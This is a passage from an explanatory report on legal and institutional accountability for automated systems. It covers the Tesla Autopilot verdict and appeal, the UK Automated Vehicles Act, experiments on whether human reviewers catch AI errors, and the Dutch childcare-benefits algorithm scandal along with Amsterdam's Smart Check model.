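Punitive damages also require much stronger proof. Florida law requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, meaning a conscious disregard for people's lives or safety. For a carmaker, the standard is a reckless disregard for human life "equivalent to manslaughter". The plaintiffs therefore had to prove much worse than carelessness to win punitive damages, although strict liability did not require them to prove that Tesla was careless.

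Bloom allowed the jury to consider punitive damages because the NTSB had warned Tesla, and Tesla had chosen not to restrict Autopilot to suitable roads even though it could have. She wrote that a jury could conclude that Tesla had disregarded human life in order to develop its product and maximise profit. In February 2025, a Florida appeal court had barred the plaintiff in another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*, from seeking punitive damages, finding that the technology was state of the art and met industry standards. Bloom distinguished that case because it was at an earlier stage and had less evidence about what Tesla knew and could have fixed. Tesla regards the evidence in the two cases as materially identical.

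### The appeal

In a decision made public on 20 February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

On 9 July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that they asked the court to enter judgment for Tesla or order a new trial. If the court did neither, they asked it to remove the punitive damages or cut them to three times the net compensatory damages.

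Florida caps punitive damages in most cases at three times the compensatory damages. Based on the full $129 million, the cap would be $387 million, well above the punitive award. If the cap is based on the net amount, meaning Tesla's share alone, it falls to $127.71 million, and the award would have to be cut by about $72 million. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution limits the punitive damages to no more than its share of the compensatory damages.

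| Possible outcome if Tesla remains liable | Compensatory ($ million) | Punitive ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict stands | 42.57 | 200.00 | 242.57 |
| Punitive damages capped at three times Tesla's share | 42.57 | 127.71 | 170.28 |
| Punitive damages equal to Tesla's share | 42.57 | 42.57 | 85.14 |
| No punitive damages | 42.57 | 0 | 42.57 |

Tesla had also asked Bloom to reduce the underlying losses to $69 million, which would bring its compensatory share down to about $23 million.

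*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which business groups filed on the same day, argues that the verdict punishes Tesla for offering one safety technology without several more, and that manufacturers will respond by withholding new features. This is a serious objection to the braking theory, since a company that tries to brake for more hazards may cause new accidents. It has less force against the evidence on strikeouts, because Tesla could have made the lockout longer without inventing anything.

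Tesla's handling of the crash data is also in dispute. In its August 2025 motion, Tesla complained that the plaintiffs had falsely told the jury there was a cover-up, even though Bloom had found no bad faith before the trial. Electrek reports that in October 2025 she sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, after an independent researcher recovered data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist. A court can hardly judge how an automated system behaved if the developer has the only record and does not produce it.

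The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026, more than seven years after the crash. A Florida bill that would have limited manufacturers' liability for driver-assistance systems died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can introduce it again.

### Why Tesla won earlier trials

Most lawsuits over Tesla crashes are settled or dismissed (Fortune, 2025), but Tesla won two Autopilot trials in California state courts in 2023. In the first, a Los Angeles jury rejected a claim by Justine Hsu, whose Model S had swerved into a kerb on a city street. In the second, a Riverside County jury cleared Tesla over the death of Micah Lee, whose Model 3 left a highway and hit a tree. Lee had been drinking, and Tesla disputed whether Autopilot was on.

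The legal claims differed too. Jurors in the Lee case found no manufacturing defect. Bloom dismissed that kind of claim in *Benavides* for lack of evidence, and the Miami jury instead considered whether the design itself was dangerous. Both sides in Miami accepted that Autopilot had been on to some degree, and the jury also heard about McGee's strikeouts and Musk's public claims.

It probably also mattered that Benavides and Angulo were bystanders who had never agreed to use Autopilot, whereas Hsu was suing over a car she had been driving. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that most people killed in Autopilot crashes were the drivers. In most states, a driver found 67% at fault would recover nothing from Tesla, even if the jury took the same view of its design.

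### When nobody is driving

If a car has no driver, a jury can't assign 67% of the fault to one. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out in advance who is responsible for how a self-driving vehicle drives in Great Britain. It covers vehicles that can travel safely and legally without a person watching in case they need to intervene. Autopilot would not qualify because it needs constant supervision.

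Each authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, typically the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives itself. Regulators can fine this company, order it to fix problems, and suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

Some vehicles will still need a person who can take over, whom the Act calls the user in charge. While the car drives itself, this person is immune from prosecution for offences arising from the way it drives, such as running a stop sign. The immunity does not cover matters such as insurance, and it ends if the car signals the person to take control and the time allowed for the handover runs out. This is a potential weakness because the person may have stopped paying attention, as the law allows, and the risk depends largely on how long the handover lasts.

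Other vehicles, such as robotaxis, may travel with no user in charge. A licensed operator must then oversee the journey and deal with problems such as breakdowns. (In the Act, the operator is an organisation, not an individual supervisor like Vasquez.)

The Act also makes it a crime for these companies to give regulators false or misleading safety information, or to withhold information they must provide. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, rising to 14 years for an aggravated offence involving death or serious injury. The manager a company nominates to answer for its information can also be prosecuted, but has a defence if they took reasonable precautions. The Act would thus let prosecutors pursue managers without having to prove that they caused a particular crash.

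The Act deals with marketing more directly than Florida law does. It makes it an offence to market an unauthorised vehicle in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can safely drive itself without monitoring. Prosecutors would not need to find a driver who relied on the advertisement or wait for someone to get hurt.

Compensation is handled separately under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. The insurer of a vehicle that causes an accident while driving itself must pay the victim, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. A bystander in Angulo's position would not have to prove a design defect first.

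The 2018 Act has been in force since 2021, but most of the 2024 Act takes effect only when ministers bring it in through regulations. The government plans to have the full system, including authorisation, immunity for users in charge and operator licensing, working in the second half of 2027. In June 2025 it said it would bring forward the Act's permit scheme for taxi-like and bus-like services, to allow trials without a safety driver from spring 2026.

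## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch an AI system's mistakes

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act excuses the person in a self-driving car from answering for how it drives. Rules on hiring, lending, policing and welfare more often allow an algorithm to advise but require a person to make or approve the decision, so that somebody can catch mistakes and answer for the result. This works only if the person can tell good advice from bad.

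### Ben Green's case against human oversight

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. An agency can comply by having an official approve everything, and in courts and child welfare a person usually made the final decision already. Another 14 stress that officials must be free to depart from the algorithm's advice. The other seven call for "meaningful" oversight without defining it, though they suggest that a reviewer should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh other information.

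Green first claims that people do not perform the oversight these policies expect of them. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often err the other way, by overruling algorithms that recommend releasing a defendant. They also often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Training reduces automation bias, or undue deference to a machine, but does not remove it. Part of the problem is that agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the staff to find its mistakes.

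The second claim is that the requirement lends legitimacy to bad systems. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the program. Green points out that if a risk score can't change any sentences, judges have no reason to see it.

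In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators, though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators deserved some blame, but they had not chosen the system. The case fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone better than the Tempe crash does.

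Green qualifies the first claim by accepting that algorithmic advice can make people's predictions more accurate. He says people are bad at deciding when to depart from that advice, but cites an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of a screening algorithm's errors. He supports the second claim more with examples than with measurement, and does not estimate how many agencies would have dropped a bad algorithm if they could not have pointed to a human reviewer.

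### Professionals who knew the advice was biased

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the largest tests of the first claim, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany, who did sums for five minutes and played a game in which they received money and chose how much to give back. The researchers then trained programs to predict who would do well at each task. A "generic" version used gender, nationality and other information, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" version left out gender and nationality.

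Next, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each saw 12 pairs of these people and chose whom to hire or lend to. About a third had no program to advise them, a third had the fair program and a third had the generic one. The researchers told the group with the generic program that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how much weight it gave to gender and nationality.

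The warning made no measurable difference, because professionals were as likely to follow the generic program as the fair one. On their own, they had somewhat favoured women. With the generic program, they favoured men and discriminated against Italians. The fair program removed the gender gap but not the nationality bias.

Yet the professionals followed neither program closely. Even when a program gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. That description fits the low rate of agreement, but the result isn't reassuring, because the biased advice still changed who got the job or the loan. A useful reviewer has to reject bad advice in particular,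 and the professionals discounted good and bad advice alike.

The payments probably influenced the professionals' choices. They earned money according to how well a chosen applicant had performed, and nothing for being fair. The generic program was also somewhat more accurate, at about 91% against 85% for the fair one, although the researchers did not check this on a separate set of people. The experiment therefore mostly shows what professionals do when they are not paid to be fair, which is perhaps close to ordinary commercial conditions. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the program.

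### Doctors given wrong advice

Doctors in recent trials have tended to trust AI too much. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

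Half of the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted serious errors in three of the six cases. Markers scored each doctor's reasoning without knowing which group the doctor was in. Doctors with unaltered advice averaged 84.9% and the others 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%.

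This trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so it cannot show that flawed advice is worse than none. Other studies suggest it is. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct advice greatly improved their decisions but wrong advice made them less accurate than they had been without advice. *From model failure to system harm* summarises a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points. Showing clinicians which parts of the image had influenced the AI did not significantly reduce this drop.

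Experience helps reviewers catch an AI system's mistakes, but less than one might hope. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

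| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested two aids for reviewers in a follow-up trial with 72 doctors trained in AI. Three of ChatGPT's six recommendations again contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and, for each case, a traffic light showing how accurate three other language models rated the recommendation. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light is a technical control that supports the human reviewer, and it would presumably fail when all the models make the same mistake.

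There is also evidence that doctors can catch errors unaided. In the randomised trial in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists worked with AMIE, a medical language model from Google, and reported clinically significant hallucinations (invented facts) in 6.5% of its responses. They mostly identified AMIE's hallucinations, and their assessments with its help had fewer errors overall. The 6.5% figure is their own count, so it would not include any hallucinations they missed. AMIE's mistakes may have been easier to spot than planted ones. One was a heart abnormality that the scan report did not mention, which a doctor could check by reading the report.

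Human reviewers sometimes make an AI system's results worse. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors scored 76% with a language model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people used AI to judge whether tutors had praised students appropriately, and in most conditions they were less accurate than the AI alone. Language models have improved a great deal since 2024, so it is now harder for a reviewer to improve on their accuracy. It may still be worth keeping a person who can explain the decision, but an organisation that does so for this reason should not count that person as a safety check.

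### When reviewers have to justify themselves

People may feel less responsible for a task they share with a machine, much as they do for one they share with colleagues. *Check the box!*, a study of automation bias in hiring, calls this diffusion of responsibility. An obvious remedy is to tell reviewers they will have to explain their decisions.

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether accountability reduces the errors people make when using an automated aid. Students did a simulated flight task. Those who expected to justify their overall performance, or the accuracy of their decisions, were less likely than students who did not to miss a problem that the aid had missed, and less likely to follow the aid when other instruments contradicted it. Making students accountable for other parts of the task did not have the same effect.

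The remedy had less clear results with professionals. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in simulated flights, telling them that they would be accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. But the researchers found this pattern afterwards, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. Pilots are also accountable for their flying every working day, so telling them this in the experiment may have added little.

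A later experiment, again with students, showed a clearer benefit. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified enemies in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more errors, but the difference disappeared among students who were accountable for their results. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) tested rewards instead of explanations, and found that changing people's incentives significantly reduced their overreliance on AI advice and improved the combined performance of people and AI. The paper attributes overreliance partly to the way organisations set up the work, which usually gives people little reason to think for themselves.

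Pressure to justify a decision can also backfire if the machine's recommendation is the easiest decision to justify. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that people who must answer to someone may choose what that person would prefer, even if it isn't the best decision. *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* raises a similar worry that psychiatrists may defer to a risk score because they fear having to defend departing from it. This argument comes from research on defensive medicine, and there is little direct evidence from psychiatry.

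Green mentions that some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for every override. This rule makes officials accountable for disagreeing with the algorithm but not for agreeing with it. It might discourage the bad overrides by judges that Green describes, but it would also discourage good ones. The 2000 experiment suggests holding reviewers accountable for accuracy whether they agree or disagree with the algorithm, for instance by requiring them to explain a random sample of the cases in which they agreed.

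### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence in favour of combining people and AI comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden. In one arm, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard there. In the other, an AI program first gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10 and also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains. The score therefore determined how much human attention a mammogram received, but a person still looked at every one.

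*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results of the trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. Its main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening finds nothing, either before the next round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. This measure reveals mistakes that the radiologist and the program made together. The detection figures below come from earlier results reported in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

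| Measure | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial therefore does not prove that AI reduced these cancers, and the true rate could be somewhat higher than the standard one. Researchers had set out to show that it was no more than 20% higher, and the upper end of the interval falls just inside that limit. The evidence that AI improved sensitivity is stronger, although sensitivity did not improve for cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding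 tissue.

MASAI shows that a human and an AI program can do better together than two humans. It does not show that radiologists are good at catching the program's mistakes, because the trial compared the overall results of the two arrangements, not individual corrections. The Swedish radiologists might have been as easily misled as those in Dratsch's experiment, and the results could still be good if the program was seldom wrong.

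MASAI is less of a counterexample to Green than it first appears. Green wants agencies to give evidence that a combination of algorithm and reviewer works before they adopt it, and to submit their case for public approval. MASAI provides the evidence he asks for, and few of the government systems in his article had similar evidence.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score passed a set threshold, the case went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports research supporting this order. Clinicians deferred more to an AI's suggestion when they saw it before forming their own view. However, this arrangement saves less of the radiologists' time at the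 first reading than MASAI's does.

### What happens over years of ordinary work

Most of these experiments lasted no more than a few hours and had a much higher error rate than a working system usually would. In Pakistan half of the treatment group's recommendations were wrong, and in Dratsch's experiment 12 of 40 were. Reviewers at work also have colleagues, interruptions and a queue. The NTSB noted after the Tempe crash that people watch a reliable machine less closely, so the experiments may understate the share of errors that reviewers miss at work.

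Short experiments also cannot show whether people lose the skill they need to check the machine. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* gives some reason for concern. In its experiments, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away, and applied the same bias to ambiguous cases. It is not known whether this lasts for months, or what happens to radiologists who train with AI from the start and never learn to read scans without it.

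MASAI followed real patients for about two years, which gives much better evidence than a set of written cases. But Clinical Services Journal's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* notes that the study's radiologists were moderately to highly experienced and that the researchers did not record the women's race or ethnicity. Later screening rounds still need study.

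The software changes too. MASAI used version 1.7 of the program Transpara. On Norwegian mammograms, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the figure stayed at about 45%. A hospital that installs the update is using a division of work that MASAI did not test, even though the update looks like an improvement.

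### What a reviewer needs

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. By that standard, adding a reviewer doesn't improve oversight unless the reviewer can help prevent or reduce harm. The evidence suggests that a reviewer's ability to do so depends on several conditions.

The doctors in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, and planted errors still misled them. A reviewer with only a few seconds per decision can probably do little more than approve it. Gaube and colleagues therefore want organisations to set aside time for checking, and to have other staff look across many decisions for patterns that a person reviewing one case cannot see.

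Reviewers need evidence that they can check independently of the AI, such as the original scan or application. An explanation from the AI is a poor substitute, and its effect depends on its format. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found that radiologists did best when a model set out its reasoning step by step. A list of possible diagnoses, a format more familiar to doctors, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

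A reviewer must know both the subject and the system's typical failures. In Dratsch's experiment, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong AI suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but still failed to resist them more than half the time.

Reviewers need the **authority to overrule** the AI system, including freedom from pressure, since the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study were unwilling to challenge their employers' guidelines. But the American judges show that people who have this authority won't necessarily use it well.

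**Measured error rates for the person and the machine together.** Suppose a machine is wrong in a fraction *e* of cases. The reviewer corrects a fraction *c* of those errors, but wrongly changes a fraction *w* of the machine's correct answers. The joint error rate is then

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

and the reviewer improves on the machine only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*w*. If the machine makes 200 errors in 10,000 decisions and the reviewer corrects half of them, 100 remain. But if the reviewer also spoils 2% of the 9,800 correct decisions, that adds 196 errors, for a total of 296. To do any good, this reviewer would have to spoil fewer than about 1% of the correct decisions.

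In an early experiment for NASA, described in Skitka's report *Automation*, students handled 100 events in a simulated cockpit. Some had an automated aid that was wrong or silent on 12 of the events. On average, these students handled 5.6 of those 12 correctly but got about five of the other 88 wrong. They scored 88.7, well above the 83.7 scored by students without the aid. Always following the aid would have scored 88, so the students' corrections barely outweighed the errors they added.

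An agency can calculate these rates only if it eventually learns the right answer, as cancer screening programmes do when a tumour appears. In hiring, people disagree about what a fair decision would have been, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) asks whether a deployer's reviewer has to accept the developer's idea of fairness. It concludes that, for now, expert testimony is the only workable way to prove that automation bias affected a decision. A rejected applicant could therefore find it very hard to show that the reviewer had merely accepted the system's output.

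## Dutch welfare algorithms: a national scandal and a city that stopped its own model

If the rules are harsh enough, an official who checks a computer's output can apply them correctly and still ruin someone. In the Netherlands, officials decided every benefit claim that a computer model selected for checking. Yet over six years the government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. By then Amsterdam was building a welfare model meant to avoid such mistakes. The city abandoned it in 2023 after trying it on live applications.

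### How the tax authority's model selected claims

The benefits office of the Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit monthly, based on what parents report about their income and hours of care. From April 2013 to November 2019, it used a model to choose which new or changed claims an official should check. Its own staff built the model, so the office was both developer and deployer. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter from the finance ministry to parliament, explains how the model worked.

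Each month, before payments went out, the model scored every claim from 0 to 1 for the risk that it contained an error. It used dozens of indicators, including income, number of children and the distance between home and childcare. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of claims scored below 0.2. Officials checked as many of the highest-scoring claims as they had time for. Because of these checks, new claimants sometimes waited months for their first payment, while existing claimants kept their old benefit but had to wait for any increase.

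Staff trained the self-learning model on thousands of past claims that officials had judged correct or incorrect, and it learned which indicators best separated the two groups. They regularly added new examples, including claims the model itself had selected, which changed its weights. Like Matthias's lift, the model changed its own settings after installation, but people chose the indicators and decided what counted as an error.

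One indicator was whether the claimant had Dutch nationality. People with two nationalities counted as Dutch if one of them was Dutch. Staff included the indicator partly because of a recent benefit fraud involving Bulgarians, and partly because in their experience people without Dutch nationality made more mistakes on the forms. Not being Dutch raised a claimant's score by an amount that depended on the other indicators, but never enough on its own to get a claim selected. The deputy national ombudsman questioned the indicator in 2013 and, after hearing the office's explanation, concluded that the rules weren't discriminatory in design but could be in effect. The indicator lost predictive value as the model received more correct claims from foreigners, and staff removed it from the childcare model in October 2018.

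The office had a legitimate reason to look at nationality, since claimants must be Dutch or live in the country lawfully. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the data protection authority's decision to fine the finance minister, explains that this did not justify the indicator, because the office could have asked whether a claimant was Dutch, an EU citizen registered with a Dutch municipality, or someone else with a valid residence permit. Instead the model treated every foreigner as a higher risk, including those entitled to the benefit. The authority found this unlawful and discriminatory.

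Removing the indicator did not necessarily remove nationality from the model. In a letter of 21 April 2022, the Ministerie van Financiën told parliament that another indicator, the age of a person's citizen service number, was also linked to nationality. According to the model's documentation, that indicator was meant to show how long someone had been in the country.

### What the law and the officials added

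A high score sent a claim to an official for a check, without labelling the claimant a fraudster or cutting the benefit. The official knew neither the score nor the reason for the check. That should have protected claimants against automation bias, because the official had no score to defer to. But until October 2019 the office applied the law so strictly that a small error could cost a family its entire benefit. The official could stop the benefit and reclaim past payments if some information was missing, or if a parent had not paid a small part of their own contribution to the childcare costs. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld this reading of the law for years before abandoning it that month.

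Officials then made matters worse through their own decisions. They lost documents that parents had sent in. When a parent could not repay a reclaimed benefit, officials checked whether the debt had arisen through "intent or gross negligence". The Ministerie van Financiën conceded in its letter of 8 December 2021 that officials often applied this label without enough evidence, or too readily because the debt was large. Parents with the label could not get a payment plan based on their income, so some fell below the subsistence level. In some cases the tax authority also refused to join a voluntary settlement of their debts. Some households had to repay tens of thousands of euros.

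Many of the affected families had come under suspicion without the model. A separate fraud team investigated childcare agencies and then checked the parents who used them. In December 2021 the ministry said that these investigations had not used the model, but it corrected this four months later because staff had added risk scores to some fraud reports. The consultancy PwC then investigated. Its findings, summarised in the Ministerie van Financiën's letter of 1 June 2023, suggest the scores played a part in only a handful of group investigations. One of these covered 41 people, 15 of whom lost at least one benefit.

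The model itself selected far more cases. Between 2014 and 2019, officials checked more than 90,000 claims for childcare or rent benefit from about 79,000 people it had selected. Only 28% of the claims, or about 350 a month, were for childcare. (The data protection authority's decision gives a figure of 100 a month.) For both types of claim together, officials reduced the benefit in more than two thirds of cases and raised it in almost 6,000.

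The hit rate of two thirds does not show that the model found serious errors, because a claim could be judged "incorrect" over a missing document. The model learned from those judgments, so it probably became good at finding people who struggled with paperwork. The ministry found that single parents, people without Dutch nationality and families with incomes below €20,000 were overrepresented among the 1,000 highest childcare scores in one month of 2019. It attributed part of this to the design of the benefit, which pays most to people on low incomes, but could not rule out bias.

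The model alone would mostly have caused delays and small corrections. The strict rules ruined many families the model had never selected. Together, the model and the rules made some of the people least able to repay a large debt more likely to owe one.

### Who tested the model and who stopped it

While the model was in use, the office evaluated whether the software worked, how officials handled the cases and how much money the checks brought in. The ministry later admitted that nobody had thought enough about the model's purpose or its results as a whole. Staff made a start in 2018, but did not look properly at who was getting the highest scores until late 2019, when an outside advisory committee asked.

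The office stopped using the model that November because objections and complaints were piling up and it needed the staff to deal with them. Managers formally retired the model in July 2020 because it did not comply with data protection law, which required a written assessment of its risks to privacy. They approved that assessment in March 2021, eight months after retiring the model.

### Who answered, and to whom

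Outsiders did much of the early work of exposing the problem. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer, took up the cases of parents who had lost their benefits in 2014. The national ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families in 2017, and reporters at *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws then uncovered how widespread the problem was. The junior finance minister responsible, Menno Snel, resigned in December 2019.

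A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials in public and published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020. The committee blamed the tax authority and ministers, but also parliament for passing the law and the courts for upholding it. In Bovens's terms, parliament was both the forum and one of the actors. A second parliamentary inquiry, which reported in February 2024, looked at the state's fraud policy more broadly and again found fault with all three branches of government.

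In January 2021 the public prosecution service declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority, which the finance ministry had itself reported for possible discrimination and extortion by officials. Dutch law protects the state from prosecution, and the service saw no grounds to suspect individual officials of a crime. In Tempe, by contrast, the prosecutor could have charged the company but chose not to.

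The cabinet resigned a week later, on 15 January 2021. An election was already due in March, so the ministers gave up only two months of their term, and they stayed on as caretakers. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party won the most seats in the election, and in January 2022 he formed a new cabinet with the same four parties.

The cabinet's resignation provided some accountability, because voters are the highest forum a cabinet answers to and they knew about the scandal when they voted. But an election settles hundreds of questions at once, and this one took place during a pandemic, so the result was hardly a verdict on childcare benefits. A collective resignation does not distinguish a minister who ignored a warning from one who never saw it. The resignation also did not depend on knowing what the model had done. Parliament received the ministry's detailed explanation of the model ten months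 later, after Amnesty International had published a report on it and an opposition member had demanded disclosure.

#### When one state body fines another

The data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million in November 2021: €1 million for the nationality indicator, €1 million for using nationality in searches for organised fraud, and €750,000 for storing the second nationalities of Dutch citizens. In one of the fraud searches, staff looked up everyone of Ghanaian nationality who had applied for a benefit since the start of 2013, and found 6,074 people who had claimed childcare benefit. In April 2022 the authority fined the minister another €3.7 million over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's letter of 12 April 2022. The minister did not contest either fine.

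Nextens, a Dutch tax information service, observed that the government was in effect fining itself. A company's owners bear the loss from a fine and can replace the managers, but the ministry's fines came from taxpayers, including the parents it had wronged. The two fines together equal about 0.4% of the compensation the state had paid by the end of 2025, and they probably had almost no deterrent value.

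The investigation behind the first fine was more useful. It found that in July 2017 the head of the tax authority had told the regulator that nationality played no part in selecting childcare claims for extra checks, and that the office held no data on second nationalities. The office corrected these statements only in April 2019. The regulator could demand documents and publish its reasons, and the minister accepted its findings. The regulator was still pressing the tax authority almost six years after the benefits office last used the model. In August 2025 it asked the authority for a plan to test its selection tools, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (2025).

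#### Compensation

By the end of 2025, the state had assessed all but a few of the more than 69,000 people who came forward. According to Eerste Kamer (2026), a set of government answers to the Dutch senate, it had by then paid more than €1.7 billion to parents it recognised as victims. The average payment was €40,400, which implies about 42,000 recipients. About 60% of them got the minimum of €30,000.

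These sums do not cover further losses, such as a lost home or job. Parents must claim for those separately, through a procedure the government simplified after a committee recommended doing so in January 2025. A flat minimum is quick to pay, but some parents lost far more than €30,000 and others lost less. By July 2026, press reports of possible overcompensation had prompted questions in parliament, as the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) acknowledges.

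### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

Amsterdam started designing its model, Smart Check, in 2019. Caseworkers in the city screen each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the screening so that investigators would look into fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. The city hoped to save €2.4 million a year.

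The designers chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic, so that staff could see what raised a person's score. The model used 15 characteristics, including assets and previous benefit claims, and left out gender, nationality and age. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

They trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the technical account of its audit, describes two weaknesses in this data. Investigators had not applied a consistent standard for what was worth investigating. More than half of the training cases were labelled as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

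#### Choosing a definition of fairness

A model that leaves out nationality can still treat nationalities differently, because other characteristics may be correlated with it. The city therefore tested the results, and first had to decide what to measure. Lighthouse Reports calculated four common measures for the original model. In the formulas, TP is the number of people the model flagged correctly, FP the number it flagged wrongly, and TN the number it correctly did not flag.

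| Question | Formula | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| What share of all applicants did it flag? | (TP + FP) / all | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| What share of all applicants did it flag wrongly? | FP / all | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Of those with nothing to investigate, what share did it flag? | FP / (FP + TN) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
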